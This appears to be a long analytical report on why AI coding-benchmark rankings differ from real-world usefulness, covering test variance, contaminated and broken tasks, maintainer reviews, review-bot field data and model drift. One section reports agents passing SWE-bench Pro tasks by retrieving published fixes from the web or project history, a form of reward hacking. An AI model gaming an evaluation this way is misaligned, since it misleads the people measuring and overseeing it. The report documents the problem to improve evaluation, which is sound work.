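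Resource limits could change rankings as well as scores. On one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages, which under a tight limit uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others avoid this problem by writing the mathematics from scratch. Tight limits therefore favour models that use few resources, while loose limits favour those that make good use of plentiful resources. Anthropic found that the effect went in the same direction across several of its own models, but it did not rigorously test other companies' models. The effect also depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory added only 1.54 points.

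Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead below three points unless the test setups match. On the public leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scored 83.4%, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code with 83.1%. In Terminus 2, the benchmark's own harness, Claude Fable 5 led 80.4% to 78.2%. The order reversed, but each score has an error margin of about two points, so a user can't conclude much from either lead.

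Technical problems can also remove tasks from a test. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. If a model passes 70% of 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would pass, and that 4.6-point range is wider than many leads at the top of a leaderboard.

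Scores vary between runs even when nothing about the setup changes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the pass. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model's choices as predictable as possible. If two equally good tools each get one pass with a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a two-point lead would be common by chance. Averaging five passes for each tool would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.9, but it would not remove the variation due to which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, which Xu and colleagues measured.

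An average can also hide how consistent a tool is on each task. In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, Koc and colleagues (2026) made three attempts at every task with each combination of model, harness and effort. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have passed at least once in 95% of the groups of three attempts and every time in 24%. It actually did so in 75.1% and 48.8%. GPT-6 Astra therefore passes some tasks reliably and fails others reliably, with mixed results in about a quarter of the groups. They add that some of the inconsistency may come from the judge, which graded each attempt only once.

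The most useful measure of success depends on how someone will use the tool. For a person who can recognise a bad answer and try again, it is how often at least one attempt succeeds. How often all attempts succeed is more informative for a job that runs every week without supervision. A preset ranking usually reports neither. Small models can be very consistent on suitable work. The best configuration that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested solved 14 of their 15 tasks in all five attempts.

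### Access to the answers

Many coding benchmarks use bugs that programmers have already fixed in public, so an agent with internet access may find the fix and copy it. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor measured this on SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder repair tasks. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its max setting and concluded that in 63% of the successful ones, the agent had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out. In most of these, the agent had found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web. In others, it had found the fix in the project's stored history, which included changes made after the bug report.

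Cursor then deleted the history and blocked internet access, except to sites that supply standard software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain also reports results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, for 18 combinations of model and effort setting. The table shows four of them, with their ranks.

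| Model and effort | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% (1st) | 82.0% (1st) |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% (9th) | 71.6% (18th) |
| GPT-5.4 (extra high) | 79.0% (10th) | 75.2% (11th) |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% (15th) | 76.1% (8th) |

Composer 2.5 leads Opus 4.6 by about three points with open internet access but trails it by more than four without it. The ranking without access is probably the better guide for someone with a new bug, since nobody has published the fix. But blocking the internet also removes legitimate help, such as discussions of similar problems, which may explain some of the drop in scores. The size of the drop also depends on the prompt, and Jain found more copying when the instructions told the agent to keep working without stopping.

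The result is more credible because it reflects badly on Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, but it also supports Cursor's case for private tests such as its CursorBench.

A model may also have seen the answers in training, and cutting off internet access during the test doesn't fix that. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an earlier OpenAI audit found contamination and design faults in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on that benchmark says that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

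### The choice of tasks

Li and colleagues designed Claw-Eval-Live, their benchmark of office and computer-repair workflows, to keep its tasks close to what people currently want agents to do. They took the 500 most popular skills from ClawHub, a public collection of add-on skills for agents, using downloads as one sign of demand. They grouped these skills into patterns, such as transforming documents or coordinating several tools, and sorted the patterns into families. They then weighted each family by its share of the total popularity, so a family with 8% of the popularity would get about 8% of the initial task ideas.

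They turned these ideas into working tasks with files, simulated services and graders, kept 157 after trial runs, and selected 105 of those for release. The tasks and graders in a release never change, so anyone can repeat the test and compare new models with old ones. The next release starts from a new list of popular skills, with updates planned every quarter. The series can therefore follow changes in demand while each release stays stable, two goals that a benchmark usually has to trade off.

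Downloads are only a rough sign of demand. They don't measure how often people use a skill or how much the work is worth, and Li and colleagues don't claim that they do. A change in scores between two releases could come from changes in the tasks or the models, so measuring drift would require running the same models on both releases.

Another problem is that the method for choosing the final 105 tasks builds the trial ranking into the result. Li and colleagues started from an order of the leading models in the trial runs and used an optimisation program to pick the tasks that best preserved it, while keeping at least one task from every family and dropping tasks that all the trial models passed or all failed. This makes the benchmark better at separating models, but the program would tend to leave out tasks on which a model did unusually well and stronger models struggled. The final ranking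 is therefore weak evidence that the trial ranking was correct.

The scores depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which came first overall with 66.7%, passed all 18 computer-repair tasks but only 59.8% of the 87 tasks that involve business services such as email, customer records and accounts. If half the tasks had been repairs, it would have scored 80%. No model passed more than 22.2% of the human-resources tasks.

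A different mix of tasks could also change the order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 each passed 65 of the 105 tasks. Sonnet passed one more repair task than GLM-5 but one fewer service task, so a benchmark with more of either kind would separate them. Sonnet had the highest score on productivity tasks, 88.0%, although it came third overall. These differences are based on few tasks, since 19 tasks were passed by all 13 models and another 27 by none, and only the remaining 59 affect the order.

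### Tests compared with human reviewers

Changing what counts as a pass can move a score more than changing the model. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to recommend a restaurant and name the files that support its choice. Across all models and harnesses, 828 of 846 attempts picked the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they did not name the required files. Dropping that requirement would have raised the pass rate from 26% to 87%. Users need the sources if they want to check the agent's reasoning, but may not if they only want a recommendation.

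In March 2026 METR published a more direct comparison between an automated grader and project maintainers. SWE-bench Verified grades a code change by running tests, whereas in a real project a maintainer reads the change and decides whether to merge it (accept it into the project). METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

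The AI changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change. They reviewed every AI change that passed the tests, and METR counted the rest as rejected. To check this shortcut, METR had the maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had wrongly rejected a good change.

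Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the AI acceptance rates by this baseline. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, the adjusted rate would be 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' strictness. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points, so roughly a third of that gap reflects a standard that merged human code often failed to meet too.

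The uncertainty is larger than the standard error of 2.7 suggests, because METR treated the 68% as exact. That figure comes from only 47 human changes, so it has a standard error of about seven points. The gap would still be large if the baseline were seven points lower or higher, at about 20 points for a baseline of 61% and about 27 for 75%. It also remained when METR counted as acceptable any change that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way there.

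All five models did worse with the maintainers than on the tests, but for different reasons. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, which includes style and following the project's conventions. Maintainers had more complaints about the quality of GPT-5's code than Claude 4 Opus's, although GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude 4 Opus on 60. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more passing changes that maintainers said did not solve the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, and its passes rose only from 60 to 63. The study is therefore strong evidence of a level gap but only weak evidence of a rank gap.

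METR also tested whether the gap was growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 and the trend was fitted to only five models. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was reversed. METR calls this weak evidence, so it is a poor basis for arguments about drift.

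The models were also old by the time METR published, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet the most recent. Each had one attempt and couldn't revise its work after a review, whereas human programmers usually can. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems with style and conventions. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use and may have recognised some of the changes written by humans. The study measures how far a test score overstates the share of first drafts that a maintainer would accept, not how useful an agent is to a programmer who works with it.

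### Faulty tasks and a stricter benchmark

METR's comparison assumes that the tests are mostly sound, but OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. OpenAI had earlier recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's audit, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, with a researcher making the final judgement, and five software engineers also reviewed each one separately. The review by the agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

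The faults can lower or raise scores. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, such as a particular way of writing the code, and so reject correct answers. Some instructions leave out a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little and pass incomplete work. The engineers named this last fault as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents named it in 4.1%. Because neither group reviewed the tasks that the filter had passed, the true total could be higher.

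If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so at least ten points of its score must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of these passes. Jain's results suggest another explanation, since an agent that copies the published fix will pass even a test that requires details the task doesn't state. Correcting the tasks could therefore lower some models' scores and raise others', and may change their order.

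Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks and revised twenty, according to Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark. Repairs like these make scores more accurate, but scores from the new version aren't comparable with scores from the old one.

Cognition's FrontierCode tries to build the maintainer's judgement into the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June with 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each. They separated blockers, the requirements a change must meet before they would merge it, from lesser matters of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. The grading also checks whether the agent changed only the files it needed to, and runs the agent's tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail.

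This can be strict, as in a task that asked for a new function to print all warning messages. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long message but printed the remaining lines by the old method. The user would see the same text, but the maintainer had made consistent use of the function a blocker because a later edit to it could separate the lines. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, where it came first and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

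Cognition replaced this version with FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), its own Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. The two versions have different tasks, so this score doesn't measure progress since June.

Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and benefits if buyers see older benchmarks as too easy. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode's error rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but they describe this as fewer wrong passes in one place and fewer errors of both kinds in another. FrontierCode's tasks are private, which keeps the answers off the web but prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. Each task follows the standards of the maintainer who wrote it. A second maintainer might well have chosen different blockers, since METR's maintainers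 rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged.

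## Field data: benchmark rankings compared with what users did

METR's maintainers reviewed AI-written code as part of an experiment. Measuring a rank gap in ordinary use requires scoring the same tools twice, once on a fixed set of tasks and once by what users did with the results. Few organisations have both kinds of data. The most detailed comparisons come from software development, where project histories record which changes programmers later keep, fix or delete.

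### Scoring review bots by what developers fix

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project by opening a pull request, which shows the change to other people before it goes in. Review bots are AI tools that read pull requests and comment on problems such as a missing check or a security hole. No automatic test can establish whether a comment is useful, so *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) counts a comment as useful if the developer goes on to fix the problem it pointed out.

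Every day, their software searches GitHub's public event log for pull requests that any of 25 bots has commented on, and takes up to 500 per bot. It downloads the code, comments and later changes, then splits this history at the bot's review. An LLM judge, GPT-5 Nano, lists the bot's suggestions and the problems that the developer fixed afterwards, then matches the suggestions to the fixes. A suggestion that caught only part of a problem still counts as a match. The judge has scored more than 500,000 merged pull requests from 18 bots.

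Suppose a bot makes ten suggestions on a pull request. The developer fixes six of those problems and six others the bot missed. The bot's precision, the share of its suggestions that led to a matching fix, is 60%. Its recall, the share of the fixed problems it had pointed out, is 6 out of 12, or 50%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 54.5% here. F1 stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a bot can't score well by commenting on everything or by making one safe suggestion.

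More than half of the pull requests had no human activity after the bot's review. The comments may have been useless, or nobody may have read them. The default filters therefore keep only pull requests with at least one human comment or code change after the review. They also exclude pull requests that bots opened, and keep no more than 50 from any combination of author, project and bot. About 41% of the pull requests pass these filters.

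Two optional filters select for larger teams and for pull requests with a human reviewer other than the author, which leaves 9.3%. The bots' order by F1 stays similar under all the filter settings, with rank correlations of at least 0.78 between any two settings. But the bot Augment moves into first place under the strictest setting, so a team with several human reviewers might prefer a different bot from the default table's leader.

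The judge's errors could also affect the ranking. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same lists of suggestions and fixes to models from three companies, the models agreed closely on the matches (Fleiss's kappa was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). When each model also made its own lists, the correlations between their scores for individual pull requests were only 0.69 to 0.81, so making the lists seems to introduce more noise than matching them. Human experts agreed with the judge on 95 of the 111 matches they felt able to decide. All 111 came from changes of fewer than 400 lines, so the judge may do worse on larger ones.

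Even a perfect judge would measure only what developers act on. A developer may put off a valid suggestion, or fix a problem they would have found without the bot. A bot that suggests only easy fixes might look better than it is. As a check, experts rated 150 comments without knowing how the developers had responded, and judged that 60.7% identified real problems. Across 11 bots, the share of comments that identified real problems had a rank correlation of 0.69 with precision. With only 6 to 32 comments per bot, that supports a rough ordering at best.

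### Adjusting for where each bot works

Teams choose their own bots, which can distort the ranking. A bot popular with solo programmers who accept most suggestions could look better than an equally good bot whose users are harder to please.

Zhang and colleagues try to correct for this with double machine learning. For each bot, they train one model to predict a pull request's precision and another to predict whether the pull request has that bot. Both models use the same nine features, including the pull request's size, its programming language and how active the project is. Each model makes predictions only for pull requests it wasn't trained on. The researchers then subtract the predictions from the actual values, which leaves the parts of precision and bot choice that the nine features don't explain. If precision is higher than predicted on pull requests where the bot's presence is also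 unexpected, they attribute the difference to the bot.

The table compares each bot's precision with that of all the other bots together, in percentage points.

| Bot | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | +15.8 | +11.7 |
| Devin | +11.5 | +4.6 |
| Cursor | +8.9 | +2.1 |
| Greptile | +7.0 | +2.3 |
| Codex | +4.6 | +0.5 |
| Copilot | −1.5 | +1.2 |

Cubic stays well ahead, but the adjustment removes most of the lead that Cursor, Greptile and Codex had. Zhang and colleagues say the adjustment does not reorder the tools, and they report a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two columns across 12 bots. But Greptile passes Cursor, and Copilot passes Codex. These swaps involve differences of less than a point, about the size of the statistical error, so it would be safer to call each pair tied.

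A more serious weakness of the adjustment is that four of the nine features describe what happened after the bot's review: how many changes the developer made, how many other people reviewed the code, how many comments people wrote, and how many rounds of discussion followed. A good review can cause a developer to make more changes, so comparing only pull requests with the same number of later changes could remove part of the benefit the method is supposed to measure. The method also can't correct for anything outside the nine features, such as a team's experience. The adjusted figures are useful for checking how much the ranking depends on where the bots work, but they probably aren't accurate estimates of what each bot would achieve with the same users.

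### Why precision rankings carried over and F1 rankings did not

Zhang and colleagues also ran the bots offline on 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 problems. For the 11 bots scored both offline and in use, the two precision rankings correlated at 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.94. The two F1 rankings correlated at −0.05, so a bot's offline F1 rank did not predict its F1 rank in use.

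The interval for precision is wide because the comparison includes only 11 bots, even though half a million pull requests are enough to estimate a typical bot's online score to within about a point. The data support dividing the bots broadly into more and less precise groups, but not choosing between neighbours in the ranking.

Precision means much the same online and offline. A trivial or mistaken suggestion lowers it online because the developer ignores the suggestion, and offline because the experts left the problem off their list. Recall differs more because it depends on which problems a bot should have found. Online, these are the problems developers fixed according to their own priorities, while offline they come from experts who tried to list every real problem. On average, the bots' precision was 1.53 times their recall online and 0.78 times their recall offline.

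This difference in ratio also helps explain why the F1 rankings disagreed so completely, even though the precision and recall rankings each agreed moderately. The correlation for recall was 0.53, not far below that for precision, although with 11 bots it could be due to chance. F1 gives more influence to whichever of precision and recall is lower. At the online ratio, an extra point of recall raises F1 about 2.3 times as much as an extra point of precision. At the offline ratio, an extra point of precision raises F1 about 1.6 times as much as an extra point of recall. The online F1 ranking therefore favours bots that comment a lot, while the offline one favours cautious bots.

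The table shows the online scores of four bots over one month in spring 2026, with their ranks among 11.

| Bot | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76.1% (1st) | 46.9% (3rd) | 58.0% (1st) |
| Greptile | 72.8% (2nd) | 37.4% (7th) | 49.4% (6th) |
| Cursor | 68.5% (3rd) | 34.5% (8th) | 45.9% (8th) |
| CodeRabbit | 55.4% (11th) | 49.9% (1st) | 52.5% (2nd) |

CodeRabbit has the lowest precision of the 11 tools and the second-highest F1. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated F1 with more weight on precision, the agreement between the online and offline rankings rose to 0.55 and then to 0.66. An offline precision ranking can therefore give some guidance to a team that mainly wants few false alarms, but offline rankings are less useful to a team that mainly wants to miss as few bugs as possible.

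The expert list is also imperfect. Zhang and colleagues found 41 groups of similar comments in which at least three independently developed bots raised a concern that was missing from the list. They inspected the largest groups and found that many described real bugs, including one that let attackers insert code into a web page. The offline test counts these comments as false alarms, so errors in the test probably cause some of the disagreement between the two rankings.

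Pull request size affected scores more than anything else Zhang and colleagues measured. Average F1 fell from 62.5% for changes of up to 50 lines to 34.8% for changes of 1,000 lines or more, mostly because the bots found a smaller share of the problems. The drop was similar for all bots, so a team with unusually large pull requests should expect a large level gap but not necessarily a rank gap.

### Detecting when a bot changes

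The bots kept changing while Zhang and colleagues were measuring them. The researchers used a program to find lasting jumps in each bot's daily F1, and kept only jumps of at least 3.5 points that would be unlikely if the days were in random order. They found eight such jumps across six bots in about two months of data. Five matched updates the makers had publicly listed. For example, CodeRabbit's score rose by 5.2 points on the last day of a three-day series of releases, and Codex's rose by 4.1 points on the day its maker switched all reviews to a newer model.

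A match in dates is weak evidence by itself, because companies that often release updates will sometimes release one near a random jump. The evidence is stronger for a bot called Qodo, whose reviews contain a marker that identifies the version. Reviews with the old marker had the average score from before the jump, and reviews with the new one had the average from after it. The eight jumps also came at different times, so a change in the judge is an unlikely cause, because it would probably have moved every bot's scores at once.

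Zhang and colleagues had offline runs from before and after five of the jumps. All five offline scores moved in the same direction as the online scores, and four of the changes were within three points of the online change. If the offline scores had been equally likely to move either way, all five would have matched about 3% of the time. F1 was therefore useful for tracking changes in a single bot, even though it ranked the bots differently offline and online. This makes sense if each bot stays about equally cautious from one version to the next.

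These updates can make a ranking misleading even when every measurement is correct. Qodo ranked fifth offline but tenth online, where about two-thirds of its data came from a version that its maker was phasing out. That version scored 13 points lower than the new one. Leaving Qodo out raises the correlation between the online and offline precision rankings from 0.69 to 0.78. A two-month average may describe a product that no longer exists, so a buyer should check which version produced the scores.

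Several major language models came out during the same period, but not every bot improved at those times. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the software around the model matters a great deal, which agrees with the controlled tests of harnesses. They also built a review agent and ran it offline with three combinations of models. Each combination found 48 of the listed problems, though not the same 48, at costs from $87 to $491. Recall varied much more for a simpler agent that makes a single call to a model, by 15.4 points across four sets of models. The value of a better model therefore seems to depend on the harness.

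The company Martian maintains CodeReviewBench, funded the research and employs most of the authors. One author works for Greptile and another for Augment. Both companies make bots in the ranking, and the expert list builds on data they had published. Greptile's bot comes second for precision, and Augment's leads under the strictest filters. Zhang and colleagues audited the companies' data before using it, and have published their code, prompts, expert list and a sample of the online data so outsiders can check for bias.

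### Offline scores and live tests at GitHub Copilot

Random assignment removes the problem of users choosing their own tools. GitHub Copilot suggests edits while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept, dismiss or ignore each one. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes replacing three specialised models with one. The teams first combined the two models that predict edits near to and far from the cursor, then added code completion, which continues the text at the cursor.

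They scored candidate models on five offline benchmarks and tested the promising ones on randomly chosen users, half of whom kept the existing system. Twenty candidates went through a full live test. The table shows some of the rank correlations between the candidates' offline scores and their results with users. Retained characters are those a user accepts and has not reverted five minutes later.

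| Offline measure | Result with users | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted acceptances per rejection | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Predicted rejection rate | Dismissed suggestions | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Simulation Tests score | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulation Tests score | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on multi-line completions | Retained characters | 0.22 | 0.36 |
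| Predicted acceptances per rejection | Retained characters | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Number of responses with no edit | Retained characters | 0.28 | −0.19 |

The predicted acceptances and rejections in the table come from the Pseudo-Online Evaluation benchmark. Its examples are real editing situations in which users accepted or rejected an earlier model's suggestion, or in which that model suggested nothing. An LLM judge is given the earlier outcome and predicts whether the user would accept the new model's suggestion. Candidates with more predicted acceptances per predicted rejection had fewer dismissals in both phases. The benchmark's use of past behaviour may explain why its predictions matched the direction of the differences in dismissals, although the Microsoft teams also used the same examples to adjust the grader used in training.

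A model scores higher on the Simulation Tests when it makes useful suggestions in recorded editing sessions. Candidates with higher scores tended to have more dismissals, and their scores were only weakly related to acceptances. This is probably because the benchmark partly measures how often a model makes suggestions, and a model that makes more will usually have more accepted and more dismissed. Someone who used this score to find the least annoying model could easily have picked the wrong one.

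Some relationships changed sign between phases. Candidates that more often suggested nothing had slightly more retained characters in the first phase and slightly fewer in the second. The relationship between retained characters and how often a candidate withheld suggestions like those users had previously accepted went from 0.41 to −0.10.

But each correlation comes from only eight to ten live tests. With ten tests and no real relationship, correlations of 0.3 in either direction would be common, so these changes of sign could easily be noise. Even the strongest result for the acceptance ratio is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.95 to −0.09 in the first phase and from −0.92 to +0.34 in the second. The Microsoft teams found no statistically significant relationships after correcting for the number tested.

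The selection process may also make the benchmarks look worse than they are. The teams used offline scores to decide which candidates to test on users, so most of the clearly bad ones were never tested live. The remaining candidates had similar scores, which tends to weaken the correlation between scores and live results. An offline benchmark can therefore be good at rejecting broken models even if it ranks the remaining candidates poorly.

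The final model's higher offline score did not by itself lead to better results in live use. Offline, it correctly completed 82.3% of multi-line gaps in code, compared with 75.9% for the model from the first phase. In live use, it replaced both the first-phase model and a separate completion model that had worked alongside it. With no other changes, dismissals rose by 12.2% and the characters that users kept for at least 30 seconds fell by 13.3%. The teams then adapted the editor software around the model, and in a second test dismissals were 10.1% lower than with the earlier pair. That drop is not statistically significant after correcting for the 12 results they measured. A separate test of one of the software changes gave a clearer result. With the same model in both groups, preventing an ignored suggestion from reappearing in another form cut dismissals by 22.4%.

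### Cursor's private benchmark

Cursor has live data and also builds a benchmark, CursorBench, from real work. Its Cursor Blame tool traces finished code back to the request that led an agent to write it. Jain explains that this pairs each request with a solution that someone accepted. The requests are short and often vague, so Cursor uses agents as graders because they can recognise more than one correct answer. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional interview with Nate Schmidt of Cursor, describes one task that consists of an error report and the word "fix", and another in which the user blames the wrong part of the program and the model has to detect the mistake.

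This should make CursorBench closer to Cursor users' work than a benchmark of public bug reports, but the method favors some requests over others. Most come from Cursor's own engineers, who may work differently from its customers. Cursor Blame starts from finished code, so it probably misses requests that agents failed and people abandoned.

Jain says that CursorBench rankings match results with users more closely than public benchmarks do. On public benchmarks, Anthropic's small Haiku model sometimes matched or beat GPT-5, whereas CursorBench separates models that developers experience as different. Users choosing between models need this kind of evidence, but outsiders can't easily check it. Jain presents the comparison as a chart and describes the measure of users' experience as a combination of "high-level proxies". Others can't calculate the correlation or its margin of error without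 the proxies, their weights and the results for each model.

It is also unclear whether users were randomly assigned to models for this comparison. Heule and Katz describe live experiments that assign users to versions of the harness. If users chose their own models, they may have given the harder jobs to the more expensive models.

Cursor's leaderboard for CursorBench 4.1, from November 2026, lists scores, costs, token counts and step counts for 53 combinations of model and effort setting. Gemini 4 Neon leads with 65.4% at $10.67 per task. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 61.3% at its highest setting, at $48.11 per task, and 53.4% at its lowest, at $4.26. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, but the page does not give the number of tasks, so readers can't work out which differences are too small to count. The page also has no results from live use. Epoch AI publishes CursorBench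 scores too, but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so its chart is not an independent check.

The tasks in version 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and bug fixing, and later versions added planning, code review and long projects. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 63.2% on an earlier version. In Cursor's table for version 4.0, it scored 27.7%. The new tasks are probably the main reason for the drop, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

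Cursor also has a commercial interest in the ranking, since it sells access to other companies' models alongside its own. When Cursor's Composer 2.5 came out, it was slightly behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their highest effort settings but ahead of both at their default settings. Training data could also give some models an advantage. According to LLM Reference (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, Cursor disclosed such an advantage for Grok 4.5.

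Cursor could settle some of these questions without revealing CursorBench's tasks. It already publishes how often projects merge the pull requests that its cloud agents open. In June 2026, the rate was 67% for conversations in which the user sent one message and 59% for those with 12 or more, according to the Cursor Insights Lab. If Cursor randomly assigned users to models and published each model's merge rate, outsiders could compare that ranking with CursorBench's.

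### From better output to finished work

A tool can produce good code without helping people finish more software. Studies of finished work usually compare people with and without AI, so they can't rank tools. They are more useful for estimating the level gap.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers working on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. Results varied between people. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* describes a participant with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience who was 38% faster, but one person's result could be luck. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both margins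 of error included no effect. Many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the follow-up probably understates the benefit. The original slowdown is now a poor guide to current tools, but the trial remains good evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use had not changed as a control for other trends. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. The company came close to its goal after ten months. The share of changes that people later reversed did not rise, but each reviewer had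 to handle about twice as many pull requests, and more of the human reviews were approvals without comment. Three leading models came out during the study, and the gain was not clearly larger after any of them. This could mean that better benchmark scores had little immediate effect on output, but the study had no data on which model each developer used, so it can't rule out a benefit for those who switched.

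In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how far such gains carry through to finished software. As tools advanced from autocomplete to autonomous agents, the number of code changes developers saved rose by up to 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. In a standard production formula with this elasticity and equal weights on the two, making the AI side 2.8 times as productive raises output by about 24%, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by only 26%. The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app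 marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

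## Case reports: what changed after the ranking was made

A ranking can become wrong within a few weeks, as the sudden jumps in the review bots' scores suggest. Reports with known dates, many from the companies that run the tools, help explain how this happens. A provider may change the tool or how it runs. Even if the tool stays the same, its price may change, a service it depends on may fail, or users may start giving it different work.

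### A new model behind an old name

OpenAI updated both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 between March and June 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions the same questions. On 1,000 questions asking whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% and GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%, reversing their ranking on this task.

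GPT-4 also seemed to get much worse at programming. In March, 52% of its answers to 50 easy problems ran and passed the tests, but in June only 10% did. The June version had added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. Once Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, compared with 52% for March. The code itself had improved, but a workflow that ran GPT-4's answers directly would have mostly stopped working. By contrast, the accuracy of an agent that used GPT-4 to look up answers in Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version's output was often not in the format the agent's software expected.

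Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), argued that the study showed a change in the models' behaviour but not a loss of ability. The study's first version tested only prime numbers, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor added composite numbers without small factors and found that neither version of GPT-4 was really testing whether numbers were prime, since the March version called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite.

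The figures above come from a later version of the study that includes composites. But about 95% of the composites in its range have a factor below 30, so the March model could have identified most of them with little arithmetic. The criticism therefore seems right about ability, though, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, it doesn't help a user whose workflow has broken.

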